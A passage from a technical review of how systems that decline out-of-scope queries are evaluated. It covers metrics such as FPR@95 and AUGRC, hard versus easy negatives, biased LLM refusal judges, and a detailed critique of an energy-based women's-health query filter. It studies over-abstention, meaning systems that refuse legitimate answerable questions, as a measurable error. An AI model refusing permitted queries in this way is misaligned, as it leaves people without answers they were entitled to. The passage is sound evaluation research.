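- If should-decline queries are positive, the threshold catches 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of answerable queries that the system wrongly declines.
- If answerable queries are positive, the threshold lets 95% of them through, and FPR@95 is the share of should-decline queries that the system wrongly answers.

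The two meanings can give very different values of FPR@95 for the same detector and data. For example, scores for answerable queries might follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while scores for should-decline queries follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The larger spread could arise when the should-decline queries range from near to far. The threshold is then −1.29 and FPR@95 is 90% under the first meaning, compared with 1.64 and 43% under the second.

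Larson and Leach use the second meaning. They collected 1,002 newer documents that belong to the sixteen categories and 2,915 that belong to none of them. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the in-category documents, the best of thirteen trained models still accepted 59.5% of the out-of-category ones.

FPR@95 measures performance at a single threshold, which few operators would choose. A hospital, for example, may be willing to decline 15% of answerable queries, but FPR@95 does not give the false positive rate at that threshold.

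Detection error is the average of the false positive and false negative rates at a chosen threshold. Model A wrongly declines 12.5% of answerable queries and misses 40% of should-decline ones, so its detection error is 26.25%. Model B's is 50%, the same as that of a system that declines everything. Averaging the two rates makes the result independent of which class is called positive and how common each class is, but it also weighs the rates equally even when one kind of mistake is rarer or does more harm. The result also depends on how the threshold is chosen. Some researchers report the lowest detection error over all thresholds, and others report it at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%.

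### Risk against coverage

Unlike the measures that compare should-decline queries with answerable ones, the risk-coverage curve takes into account whether the answers are right. An evaluator sorts all the queries by the system's confidence, lets it answer only those with the highest confidence, then gradually more, and plots the selective risk at each coverage. In the example, A and B are two points on one curve, with a risk of 19.2% at 78% coverage and 30% at 100%. An operator who requires 80% accuracy on answered queries can see from the curve that the system can answer at least 78% of all queries.

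*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) formally defines selective risk as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by coverage. The loss is usually 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, but it can also vary with how serious the error is.

The area under this curve, usually written AURC, is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. If a model answers 300 of 1,000 queries wrong, uninformative confidence scores give an AURC of 0.30. A perfect ordering, with all 700 right answers ranked above the 300 wrong ones, gives 0.05.

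Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average makes little sense. Selective risk is useful at one fixed threshold, where it can tell a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong. But its denominator is the number of queries answered, so a single error raises the risk more when the system answers fewer queries. Averaging over all coverages therefore gives much more weight to errors made with high confidence. In a list of 1,000 queries ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds about 3.2 times as much to AURC as one in hundredth place and nearly 11 times as much as one in five-hundredth place.

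A list of ten queries with two errors shows the consequence. Ordering X puts the errors first and last, and ordering Y puts them fourth and sixth. Of the sixteen possible pairs of an error and a right answer, X puts eight in the wrong order and Y puts nine, so X is the slightly better ranking. But the AURC is 0.30 for X and 0.17 for Y, which makes Y look much better.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers at each threshold by the total number of queries, instead of by the number answered. They call the result generalized risk, and it is the probability that a query is answered and the answer is wrong. For Model A it is 15%, compared with a selective risk of 19.2%. The area under the generalized risk curve is called the AUGRC. It is 0.11 for ordering X and 0.12 for ordering Y, which agrees with the count of pairs.

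AUGRC also has a simple reading. Draw two queries at random. AUGRC is the probability that the model gets the first one wrong and is at least as confident about it as about the second (with half credit for ties). If *e* is the model's error rate when it answers everything and *R* is the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, then

AUGRC = *e* × [*e*/2 + (1 − *e*)(1 − *R*)].

With *e* = 0.3, a perfect ordering gives 0.045 and an uninformative one gives 0.15. A model that is always wrong gets 1/2, the worst possible value.

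Traub and colleagues base their case for AUGRC on five requirements for any measure that covers all thresholds. The measure should (1) depend on both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks the answers, (2) improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays fixed, (3) have a ranking part that reflects how far the order is from perfect, (4) work with any confidence score, and (5) work with any definition of error. They say AURC fails the second and third requirements. The AUROC for right and wrong answers fails the first, because a model that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time can have the same AUROC. When Traub and colleagues compared thirteen confidence scores on six classification datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of the six.

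The older measure, AURC, has some merit because it tends to favor ordering Y, which has no errors among the three most confident queries in ten. An operator who wants answers only to those three should prefer Y, but selective risk at 30% coverage is a better measure for that operator than AURC or AUGRC. AUGRC is the better summary when nobody knows the coverage in advance.

Both areas count an answered should-decline query the same as an ordinary factual error. They also depend on the mix of queries in the test. Cutting the share of should-decline queries from 20% to 5% lowers *e* from 0.30 to about 0.17 and the best attainable AUGRC from 0.045 to 0.014, even though the model is no better.

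### Mixing hard and easy negatives

AUROC does not depend on how many should-decline queries a test contains, but it depends heavily on which ones they are. Suppose a share *w* of the negatives is hard and the rest are easy. A negative drawn at random is hard with probability *w*, and in that case it outranks a random answerable query with a probability equal to the AUROC on hard negatives. The same reasoning applies to the easy ones. So

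AUROC(mixed) = *w* × AUROC(hard) + (1 − *w*) × AUROC(easy).

This holds exactly, whatever the shape of the score distributions. Take a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on hard negatives and 0.99 on easy ones. If 10% of the negatives are hard, its overall AUROC is 0.06 + 0.891, or 0.95. If 90% are hard, it is 0.54 + 0.099, or 0.64. Changing only the mix of negatives makes the same detector look either ready for use or barely functional.

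A high mixed AUROC may hide complete failure on hard negatives. If 10% of the negatives are hard, a detector that is perfect on the easy ones and no better than chance on the hard ones scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1, which is again 0.95. Readers cannot compare mixed AUROCs from two studies without knowing each study's share of hard negatives and its separate AUROCs for easy and hard ones.

Abstention recall is also an average over the easy and hard negatives, weighted by how many there are of each. Model A's 60% could come from declining 95 of 100 easy negatives and 25 of 100 hard ones. FPR@95 is a weighted average of this kind only if the answerable queries are the positive class, because then they alone set the threshold. If the should-decline queries are the positive class, changing the mix of easy and hard queries also moves the threshold. AUPR can't be combined across the two groups by such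 a simple rule.

The choice of answerable examples matters as much as the choice of unanswerable ones, but evaluators examine it less often. Larson and Leach measured how well document classifiers separated 2,915 out-of-scope documents from two different sets of legitimate ones. When the legitimate documents were old scans from the collection used to train the models, five image classifiers built on older network designs separated the groups fairly well. When the legitimate documents were newer ones from the same categories, the AUROC of these classifiers fell by 0.23 to 0.28, to between 0.59 and 0.67. The AUROC of three models that use only the page's text changed by at most 0.03. Larson and Leach infer that the image models had relied on the look of old scans, which was enough to separate the groups in the first comparison because most of the out-of-scope documents were newer and cleaner.

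A question-answering test could have the same flaw if its answerable questions came from an exam and the questions a model should decline came from a web forum. A detector could then get a high AUROC by learning to recognize exam questions.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

An evaluator who tries many thresholds on the test queries and reports the best result will overstate how well the detector works. For example, a detector whose scores are pure noise has a true detection error of 50% at every threshold. If the evaluator tests it on ten should-decline and ten answerable queries and keeps the best threshold, the reported detection error will average 38%. With a hundred of each, it will average 46%. Trying several detectors, prompts or score formulas on the same queries adds to the bias.

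To avoid this problem, researchers can choose the threshold on a separate set and keep it fixed, as Shankar and colleagues did with their validation set. When researchers report FPR@95, however, they usually find the 95% point on the same queries they then score, as Larson and Leach did. This is harmless for comparing score functions on a large test, but the resulting figure is misleading as a forecast. With 100 answerable queries, the few most extreme scores determine the threshold, which might keep noticeably more or less than 95% of future answerable queries.

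### Tests with nothing to answer

Some tests contain only negatives, the queries that a system should decline. On the 200 negatives alone, Model A scores 60%, Model B scores 0%, and a system that declines everything scores 100%. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that recognises which queries to decline from one that has started declining more queries of every kind.

Larson and Leach ran a test of this kind and acknowledged its weakness. They gave four language models the text of 2,909 of their out-of-scope documents and asked them to choose one of the sixteen categories or "none of the above". One prompt listed only the category names, another gave definitions fitted to the collection, and a third gave dictionary-style definitions. Depending on the prompt, Llama 4 Maverick rejected 3% to 8% of the documents and Qwen 3 32B rejected 51% to 64%. Each of the four models had its highest rejection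 rate with the dictionary-style prompt.

The general definitions in the third prompt may have helped the models notice when a document fits no category, or may just have made them more likely to reject any document. Larson and Leach acknowledge that a model rejecting every document would score 100%, and that they did not measure how often the same prompts made the models reject legitimate documents.

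The evaluator can easily fix this by adding answerable queries, preferably ones that resemble the negatives, and reporting over-abstention next to recall. A test with only answerable queries has the opposite problem, since Model B gets a perfect score on it.

### Judging whether a reply declines

Every count in the example depends on telling answers from refusals. This is trivial when a filter decides whether to abstain, but language models that judge prose replies make mistakes.

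Even a short reply can be hard to score. In the document test, Mistral 7B often invented a category, such as "legal document", instead of choosing "none of the above". Larson and Leach counted these replies as rejections, reasoning that the model had found no match on the list. Such replies accounted for 53% to 64% of the model's rejections, so excluding them would have cut its score by more than half.

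The most widely reported judge comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of abstention tests. Annotators examined 300 replies from two language models and agreed on whether each was an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues used half of these replies to refine the judge and the other half to test it, and they tried three models in the role. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.89, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.77, so it seldom mistook an answer for an abstention but missed nearly a quarter of the real abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of 0.88, a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83. They chose Llama because it was cheaper and about as accurate. On 150 replies, an accuracy of 0.88 has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the ranking by accuracy is unreliable.

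Those figures imply that the chosen judge also mistakes about 9% of ordinary answers for abstentions. If *r* is the true rate of abstention, the rate it reports is therefore about

0.09 + 0.74*r*.

With this judge, Model A's measured recall would be about 53% instead of 60%, its over-abstention about 18% instead of 12.5%, and its precision about 42% instead of 54.5%. Model B, which never declines, would appear to decline 9% of queries. A true 10-point difference in recall between two models would shrink to about 7 points.

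This calculation assumes that the judge errs equally often on both kinds of query, which may not be true. Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately drew a sample that mixed likely successes and likely mistakes, so the error rates on ordinary output could differ. More worryingly, the judge's instructions include the correct label for the query, along with a warning that it may be unreliable. A judge that relies on this label will tend to find abstentions where the model should have abstained and answers where it should have answered, which would inflate every model's score.

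Other checks suggest that judges wrongly report an abstention more often than they miss a real one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* compares its judge with a human annotator on 100 replies to unanswerable questions. They disagreed on 16, and in 10 of these only the judge labelled the reply an abstention. Extra abstentions on unanswerable questions make a model look better, so the paper's description of this bias as conservative is doubtful. Its claim that the bias does not favour any particular model is also doubtful, because all 100 replies came from GPT-4o-mini and the check cannot show whether the judge treats other models the same way.

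Judges can do better than this. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, the judge disagreed with the majority of three annotators on only 4 of 200 replies, all of which it wrongly labelled as abstentions by the majority's standard. The evaluators revised its instructions, which define abstention for each type of case, several times. At first the judge did not count it as abstention when an agent refused the problematic step but completed the safe ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the judge matched the human labels on 95 of 100 replies, but 77 of those replies were refusals, so a judge that labelled everything a refusal would have matched 77. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.857, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

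The judge's errors distort the results more when the same judge also guides training. Pan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B both to reward their model's replies during training and to score them afterwards on the AbstentionBench questions. (They give the accuracy of the AbstentionBench judge as 82.3%, although Kirichenko and colleagues report 88%.) If the judge tends to mistake a certain kind of hedge for an abstention, training will encourage that hedge, and the model's test score will rise as a result. Scoring the replies with a second judge from a different model family, or having people read a few hundred of them, would show how much of the gain was real.

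## A controlled experiment on training negatives in a medical question detector

A filter that accepts or declines a query before the language model writes anything can be evaluated without a judge, because its decision depends only on which side of a threshold a number falls. This makes it convenient for studying negatives, since a researcher can change the should-decline examples in the training data, keep the rest of the design fixed and count the errors. In August 2025, Shankar and colleagues at Oxford did this with their women's health detector, training it on six mixes of negatives and testing every version on hard and easy negatives. On the hard test, the choice of negatives mattered about thirty times as much as the scoring method the group set out to promote, although their abstract gives the opposite impression.

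### Where the questions came from

The answerable questions come from obstetrics and gynaecology guidelines that clinicians curated. ChatGPT-4o generated about 2.6 million questions from these documents, and the clinical team checked a subset. Shankar and colleagues then clustered the questions by wording and picked a representative 100,000, which they call anchors.

Each anchor has a positive, another in-scope question close to it in meaning. Two questions qualify as a pair only if each is the other's nearest neighbour in the embedding space. This rule removes one-sided matches, but it probably also removes unusual questions that have no close partner. If the test anchors went through the same selection, they are tidier than the questions doctors would type at work, and the detector will wrongly decline more questions in use than it did in the test.

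The hard negatives are the term swaps described earlier ("uterus" to "prostate", CA-125 to PSA). MedGemma 4B, a small medical language model, filtered them, and one was kept for each anchor. The easy negatives come from MedMCQA and SQuAD. In every case, the reason for declining is that the question is out of scope.

Some of these labels look doubtful. MedMCQA covers many medical subjects, and Shankar and colleagues do not describe removing any gynaecology questions from it. One of the source documents is an article on workplace-based assessment, and a question written from it may contain no gynaecological term to swap.

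Another group, the "mid-range" negatives, consists of in-scope questions from a reserve part of the same corpus that are moderately similar to the anchor. They make sense for teaching a network that two questions differ in meaning, but the energy detector also learns to give them a higher energy than the positives, which in effect labels answerable questions as ones to decline. The same sort of question appears elsewhere in training as a positive, so the two effects may largely cancel out.

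### What each detector computes

A ready-made embedding model, BGE-M3, turns each question into a list of 1,024 numbers. A small network called the projector reduces the list to 256 numbers and rescales it to length 1, so only its direction carries information. If BGE-M3 places questions about the uterus close to questions about the prostate, training the projector can move them apart.

The energy head is another small network, which turns the 256 numbers into one, the energy. The word comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be found in a low-energy state. In a full energy-based model, the probability of an input *x* is

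*p*(*x*) = e^(−*E*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the total of e^(−*E*) over every possible input. Nobody can compute *Z* for all possible questions, and Shankar and colleagues don't need it. They train the energy only to be lower for in-scope questions than for negatives. It is therefore a learned ranking and does not estimate how common a question is, which is to its credit, given the objections to density scores.

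The softmax head is the baseline. It produces two numbers, *z*₀ for in-scope and *z*₁ for out-of-scope, and converts them into a probability:

*P*(out of scope) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*z*₁ − *z*₀))).

This probability depends only on the difference *z*₁ − *z*₀, so the softmax head also computes a single number. Both heads have one hidden layer of the same size and can produce the same scores. Ranking questions by the probability or by the difference gives the same order and the same AUROC. Any difference between the two detectors must therefore come from how they were trained, so Shankar and colleagues' comparison of energy with probability is actually a comparison of two loss functions.

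The third detector involves no training. It finds the five stored questions whose BGE-M3 embeddings are most similar to the query's and declines if they are not similar enough. This is a density method, because it measures how densely stored questions surround the query.

### The loss, term by term

A loss is a number that grows when a network's outputs are wrong, and training adjusts the network to shrink it. The energy detector's loss compares an anchor *A* and its positive *P* with negatives *N*. Its similarity term is

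softplus(*m* + cos(*A*, *N*) − cos(*A*, *P*)).

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists pointing the same way, and *m* is a margin. Softplus is a smoothed version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. With a margin of 0.3, a positive at similarity 0.9 and a negative at 0.7, the penalty is about 0.1. It shrinks toward zero once the negative's similarity falls below 0.6.

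The energy term has the same form:

λ × softplus(*E*(*P*) − *E*(*N*) + *m*′),

where λ sets its weight against the similarity term and *m*′ is a separate margin. If the positive has an energy of 0.2, the negative 0.5 and the margin is 1, the energies fall 0.7 short of the required gap. Only the difference between energies counts. Adding ten to every energy would leave this term unchanged, so an energy of, say, 1.4 means nothing until somebody has set a threshold on labelled queries.

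For each anchor, Shankar and colleagues draw *K* negatives at random from a pool of easy, mid-range and other in-scope questions. They add the two penalties for each negative to get ℓ₁ to ℓ*K*, and combine these as

(1/*T*) × log(e^(*T*ℓ₁) + … + e^(*T*ℓ*K*)).

The setting *T* controls how much the worst mistake dominates the correction to the network. Suppose three negatives have penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. When *T* is near zero, the three count almost equally. The worst one accounts for 76% of the correction when *T* is 1 and practically all of it when *T* is 5.

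Two further penalties, each with its own weight, complete the loss. One applies to the worst-scoring easy negative and the other to the anchor's own hard negative. Because every anchor comes with its hard negative, the detector is trained on a near miss for each in-scope question.

The softmax detector has a much simpler loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For a hard negative, the loss is 0.1 if the detector gives a 90% probability of being out of scope, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. This loss has no similarity term and no special penalty for the paired hard negative.

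Shankar and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how many negatives the two detectors were trained on. In their methods section, they write that both heads were trained on equal numbers of negatives per batch. In their introduction, they write that the softmax detector did better on easy queries because it learned from all the negatives in each batch, while the energy detector learned from a sample.

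### Results for the six mixes

The table shows AUROC. "No easy" and "no hard" evidently keep the mid-range questions, which the "only" mixes leave out.

| Negatives in training | Softmax, hard test | Softmax, easy test | Softmax, mixed test | Energy, easy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.981 |
| Hard and easy | 0.948 | above 0.98 | 0.971 | above 0.98 |
| Hard only | 0.955 | 0.765 | 0.861 | 0.720 |
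| No easy | 0.954 | 0.663 | 0.812 | 0.633 |
| Easy only | 0.577 | 0.997 | 0.787 | 0.997 |
| No hard | 0.586 | 0.997 | 0.790 | 0.997 |

On the hard test, the energy detector reached an AUROC of 0.961 after training on all the negatives, compared with 0.949 for softmax, and Shankar and colleagues report that it led whenever training included hard negatives. The nearest-neighbour detector is not trained on negatives, so its AUROC is the same in every row: 0.855 on the hard test, 0.998 on the easy one and 0.926 on the mixed one. The mixed score is almost exactly the mean of the other two, as it must be if the mixed test has equal shares of hard and easy negatives. The softmax scores on the mixed test are also within 0.004 of the mean of the hard and easy scores, so the mixed test adds no independent evidence about ranking.

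Training on one kind of negative helped the detectors very little with the other. After easy-only training, softmax ranked hard negatives barely better than chance. When trained without easy negatives, both detectors did poorly on questions unrelated to gynaecology. This seems odd at first, because a question about an encyclopedia article should be easier to reject than one about the prostate.

The embeddings contain the necessary information, since the nearest-neighbour detector uses them raw, without the projector, and still scores 0.855 on the hard test and 0.998 on the easy one. Training a network on the wrong negatives gives worse results than no training, because the network learns to keep whatever separates the classes it was shown and discard the rest. A projector trained only on term swaps, for example, might keep little beyond the direction that separates gynaecological vocabulary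 from other medical vocabulary, and an encyclopedia question could land anywhere along it. The image classifier trained on porcupines and cups failed on hamsters in much the same way.

This suggests running the nearest-neighbour check alongside a trained detector and declining if either flags the query, an easy remedy that Shankar and colleagues did not try. The nearest-neighbour check would catch the far queries even if the trained detector missed them. Over-abstention would rise, but to no more than the sum of the two detectors' rates.

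The mid-range questions had little effect when easy negatives were also present. On the hard test, softmax scored 0.949 with the mid-range questions and 0.948 without them. When the only other negatives were hard ones, adding mid-range questions lowered the easy-test score from 0.765 to 0.663 for softmax and from 0.720 to 0.633 for energy. This drop would be expected if labelling answerable questions as negatives confuses a detector, but each figure appears to come from a single training run, and the drop could have another cause.

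### What the false positive rates mean

Shankar and colleagues also report FPR@95, which has two possible meanings depending on which class is positive. They do not state the positive class outright, but their softmax results make it clear.

| Negatives in training | Hard test | Easy test | Mean of the two | Mixed test, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.358 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.169 |
| Hard only | 0.325 | 0.978 | 0.65 | 0.896 |
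| No easy | 0.336 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.992 |
| Easy only | 0.958 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.911 |
| No hard | 0.958 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.914 |

The figures make sense if should-decline questions are the positive class. To catch 95% of an even mix after easy-only training, the detector must catch all the easy negatives and 90% of the hard ones. A detector close to guessing on the hard ones can do that only by also declining about 90% of the answerable questions, and the reported rate is 91.1%. If answerable questions were positive, they alone would determine the threshold, and the mixed figure would have to be the mean of the other two, but it is far from the mean in four of the five rows.

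FPR@95 here is the share of legitimate questions that the system refuses when it catches 95% of the negatives. With all negatives in training, the energy detector's FPR@95 on the hard test is 0.235. If 50 of 1,000 queries at the hospital were hard negatives, catching 47 or 48 of them would mean refusing about 223 legitimate questions with the energy detector and about 340 with the softmax detector. That is a real improvement, but a clinic that had nearly a quarter of its legitimate questions refused would probably accept a few more dangerous ones to reduce the refusals.

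Shankar and colleagues report a rate of 0.331 and an AUROC of 0.950 for softmax in their abstract, but 0.358 and 0.949 in their results table. They don't explain the differences. The abstract's figures make the softmax baseline look better than the table does, so the discrepancy doesn't favour their method.

### Negatives or energy?

The larger inconsistency concerns the main finding. According to the abstract, robustness "stems primarily from the energy scoring head", and including or excluding particular types of negatives is "not essential for generalisation to hard cases". Yet Shankar and colleagues list among their contributions, in the introduction, the finding that generalisation requires combining hard and easy negatives, and they repeat this in their results and discussion.

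The abstract's claim is true of easy negatives and mid-range questions but false of hard negatives. The softmax detector did slightly better on the hard test without easy negatives, scoring 0.954 or 0.955. Removing the hard negatives lowered its score from 0.949 to 0.586.

The energy head, like softmax, seems to have needed hard negatives. Shankar and colleagues write that mixed-test AUROC fell from 0.970 with all negatives to 0.787 with easy ones only and 0.803 without easy ones. These figures are presumably the energy detector's, because two of them differ from the softmax results in the table (0.971 and 0.812) and the passage defends the design of the energy model. If the mixed score is the mean of the easy-test and hard-test scores, the energy detector's hard-test AUROC after easy-only training was 2 × 0.787 − 0.997, or about 0.58, the same as for softmax. The corresponding figure for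 training without easy negatives is about 0.97.

Changing the negatives moved hard-test AUROC by about 0.37, while changing the loss moved it by 0.012. The smaller effect may still be worth having. Detection error on the hard test was 0.073 for energy and 0.102 for softmax, or about 15 mistakes versus 20 on a set of 100 answerable questions and 100 hard negatives. But the softmax score ranged from 0.948 to 0.955 across the four mixes that included hard negatives, and without repeated runs it is hard to know how much of the 0.012 difference would remain with a different random start.

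On the easy test the order reverses, with softmax ahead by 0.014. A weighted average of the two tests shows where the energy detector comes out on top overall:

0.961*w* + 0.981(1 − *w*) > 0.949*w* + 0.995(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the share of should-decline queries that are hard. The inequality holds when *w* exceeds 0.54. A hospital that expected mostly stray questions about finance would get a better overall ranking from softmax. One that worried chiefly about near misses, as it probably should, would choose energy.

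Even the gain on hard queries cannot be attributed to the scoring head alone. The energy detector's training also included the similarity term and a dedicated penalty for hard negatives, and either could account for an advantage of this size. Shankar and colleagues describe two other trials, one without the energy head and one without the penalty for easy negatives, which might have helped separate these effects, but they discuss neither in their results section. A fairer comparison would train the softmax head with the same similarity term and extra weight on hard negatives.

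Energy-based fine-tuning also performed best when Shah (2026) compared six detection methods on a fine-grained set of plant disease images, and it did not reduce accuracy on the familiar classes. Shah attributes the gains to both a rearranged embedding space and a better-calibrated score. This is consistent with the Oxford detector, where a loss that reshapes the projector's output could matter more than the type of final score.

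### A threshold that did not transfer

On the hard test, the nearest-neighbour detector has a respectable AUROC of 0.855, but its detection error is above 0.42, not far from the 0.5 of a system that declines everything. The AUROC implies that a much better threshold existed.

Let *J* be the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate at any threshold. The lowest possible detection error is then

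*e* = (1 − *J*)/2.

On the ROC curve, the true positive rate can never exceed the false positive rate plus *J*, and it can never exceed 1. The largest area that fits under those two limits is 1 − (1 − *J*)²/2. Since 1 − *J* equals 2*e*,

AUROC ≤ 1 − 2*e*²,

and rearranging gives

*e* ≤ √((1 − AUROC)/2).

For an AUROC of 0.855, the right-hand side is √0.0725, or 0.27. Some threshold on the hard test must therefore have a detection error of 0.27 or less, and if the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the best would be about 0.23. Conversely, if 0.42 really were the lowest error available, the AUROC could not exceed 0.65. (The softmax detector passes this check. Its detection error of 0.102 is below its limit of 0.16, and even after easy-only training its 0.428 is below 0.46.)

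Shankar and colleagues fixed their thresholds on validation data, and the nearest-neighbour threshold evidently did not suit the hard test. They don't specify which negatives they used to set it, but it was probably tuned to reject easy ones. On the easy test, the detection error is 0.015, so the two error rates add up to 0.03. On the hard test, they add up to more than 0.84. If the same threshold applied to both tests, the detector wrongly declined at most 3% of the answerable questions, so it must have let through more than 81% of the hard negatives.

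On this reading, the hard negatives are less similar to the stored questions than a typical anchor is, but much more similar than a SQuAD question is, so a threshold tuned on far queries accepts nearly all of them. Raising the required similarity would have rejected many more, but would also have caused some over-abstention.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nearest-neighbour density fails on confusable examples. Their AUROC figures support a milder conclusion, that the method ranks hard negatives less well than a detector trained on them and also had a badly placed threshold in this test. If its detection error with a better threshold fell between the bell-curve estimate and the bound, it would still be roughly three to four times the energy detector's 0.073, so the order of the methods would not change. For a hospital, the result is a warning about validation data, because a detector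 tuned on stray questions can look almost flawless and then answer four out of five near misses.

### The workshop version

The group also presented the work at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on generative AI for health, under the title *The Energy to Say No*. In that version, the energy model has a slightly different name, the margin-structured energy-based model, and the numbers are quite different.

| | Hard test | Easy test | Mixed test |
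|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, workshop version | 0.946 | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| Softmax, workshop version | 0.895 | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| Energy, August version | 0.961 | 0.981 | about 0.97 |
| Softmax, August version | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.971 |

In the workshop version, the energy detector leads by 0.051 on the hard test, more than four times its lead in the August paper. It also leads on the easy test, where softmax leads in the August paper. On the hard test, the false positive rates at 95% are 41.3% for energy and 69.4% for softmax, compared with 23.5% and 35.8% in the August paper.

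The softmax baseline accounts for most of the difference. Its hard-test AUROC is 0.054 lower in the workshop version, while the energy detector's is 0.015 lower. The two softmax set-ups therefore differ from each other by more than softmax differs from energy within either paper. According to the workshop abstract, training and validation used identical in-batch negatives, which may be part of the reason. In the August paper, the group refers to a "corrected methodology" for its benchmark but does not reconcile the two sets of results. The papers therefore don't provide a single estimate of what energy training gains over softmax. The gain is positive on hard queries in both, but its size depends on how carefully the baseline was trained.

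The workshop version, *The Energy to Say No*, also compares the energy model with ODIN, which adjusts a classifier's confidence, and with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data relative to its spread. It presents a combination of hard and easy negatives as essential for robust performance, and reports that the order in which training introduces them made little difference once both were present. The August abstract takes the opposite position on the role of negatives, but the August table supports the workshop version.

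### What the hard test leaves out

The hard negatives in the test come from the same generator as those in training, with the same prompt, term-swapping rule and MedGemma filter; only the anchors differ. A detector can therefore score well by learning this generator's patterns. The generator often replaces gynaecological words with words from other specialties, so a detector that had only learned to decline questions containing "prostate" or "PSA" might score well. Shankar and colleagues report no comparison with a simple word-based classifier, which would show how well a detector can score from such words alone.

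Most of the near-distribution queries they describe as hazardous keep much of the vocabulary of women's health but fail on some other point, such as a question about paediatric gynaecology or about a local hospital policy missing from the documents. Swapping "uterus" for "prostate" doesn't produce queries like these, so an AUROC of 0.961 on term swaps is weak evidence about the running example here, the question on the non-pregnant adult with diabetes. The dependence on training negatives gives some reason for pessimism. If a detector trained on SQuAD and MedMCQA learned almost nothing about prostate questions, a detector trained on prostate questions may have learned little about the diabetes question. Only a test with hard negatives from another source, ideally queries that real users typed, could settle this.

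Shankar and colleagues also argue that a system should abstain unless the retrieved evidence is specific enough, but their detector's only input is the question.

Finally, the experiment tested only the filter. Clinicians helped to prepare the data, but no language model answered the questions that passed, and no clinicians used the system. The results therefore can't show how many harmful answers the filter would prevent, because the language model behind it might have declined some of the hard negatives unprompted, or answered them all. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues tested whether models themselves abstain, using medical multiple-choice questions that included an explicit option to do so. They found that even highly accurate models often fail to choose that option when they are uncertain.

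A scope filter also doesn't help with legitimate questions that the model gets wrong. Shankar and colleagues recount an earlier evaluation on questions from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, in which ChatGPT did no better than a coin toss on clinical reasoning and often sounded confident anyway. Those questions are all in scope, so even a perfect scope detector would pass them. Shankar and colleagues suggest adding semantic entropy for such cases, which has the model write several answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning. The energy filter would run first because it needs little computation, and the slower semantic entropy check would handle borderline or high-stakes queries. Their discussion states that the energy method outperforms semantic entropy, but their experiment compares it only with softmax and nearest neighbours.

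## Other experiments that vary the training negatives

In the medical experiment, a detector trained without hard negatives could barely distinguish near misses from legitimate questions. That experiment used small networks, one specialty and one way of generating negatives. Later experiments in other settings give conflicting results on whether hard negatives are necessary, in large part because research groups define random negatives differently.

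### Hard negatives for comparing answers

Semantic entropy and related methods depend on telling whether two sampled answers state the same fact. Ready-made text embeddings are poor at this, since answers such as "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" are nearly identical except for the key fact. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) changed only the key fact in correct answers and found an average similarity of 0.91 between the original and altered versions.

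They therefore trained an encoder on triplets, each made of a correct answer *A*, a second correct answer *P* to the same question, and a negative *N*. The loss is

max(0, cos(*A*, *N*) − cos(*A*, *P*) + 0.2),

which falls to zero once the negative is less similar to *A* than the positive is, by at least 0.2. The hard negatives were incorrect answers to the same question, and the random ones were answers to other questions. The results are averages over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

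| Training of the encoder | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.679 |
| Positives only | 0.650 |
| Positives and random negatives | 0.705 |
| Positives and hard negatives | 0.759 |

AUROC here compares wrong answers with right ones. The encoder helps rank answers by reliability but does not reject queries. Its negatives are answers that disagree with another answer, not questions the system should decline. A developer could make the system decline whenever uncertainty is high, but Hoche and colleagues did not test how well that would work.

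Training on positives alone probably does harm because an encoder can minimize the loss by placing all texts close together. The loss also explains why the encoder learns little from random negatives. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and an unrelated answer has 0.1, the loss is already zero and the encoder learns nothing from the triplet. A wrong answer to the same question might start at 0.85, which gives a loss of 0.15. Hard negatives gave the best result on all six datasets and for all six models, while random negatives were not reliably better than no training. On VizWiz, a set of visual questions from blind people, random negatives lowered AUROC from 0.705 to 0.697.

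### Random negatives for wrong images

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The paper is about models that answer questions about images. These models often answer confidently even when the image is blank or the wrong one. They should decline in these cases because the image doesn't contain the answer.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 questions from ten domains, including chest radiographs, documents and video frames. Each question appeared four times: with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain, and a wrong image from another domain. The model learned to answer when the question came with its own image and to decline otherwise. In a preregistered comparison, they replaced both kinds of wrong image with images drawn at random from the training set.

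The first three columns of results give the share of invalid inputs that the model answered as if the image supported the question.

| Images used in training | Same-domain wrong image | Other-domain wrong image | Blank image | Real images declined | Accuracy on real images |
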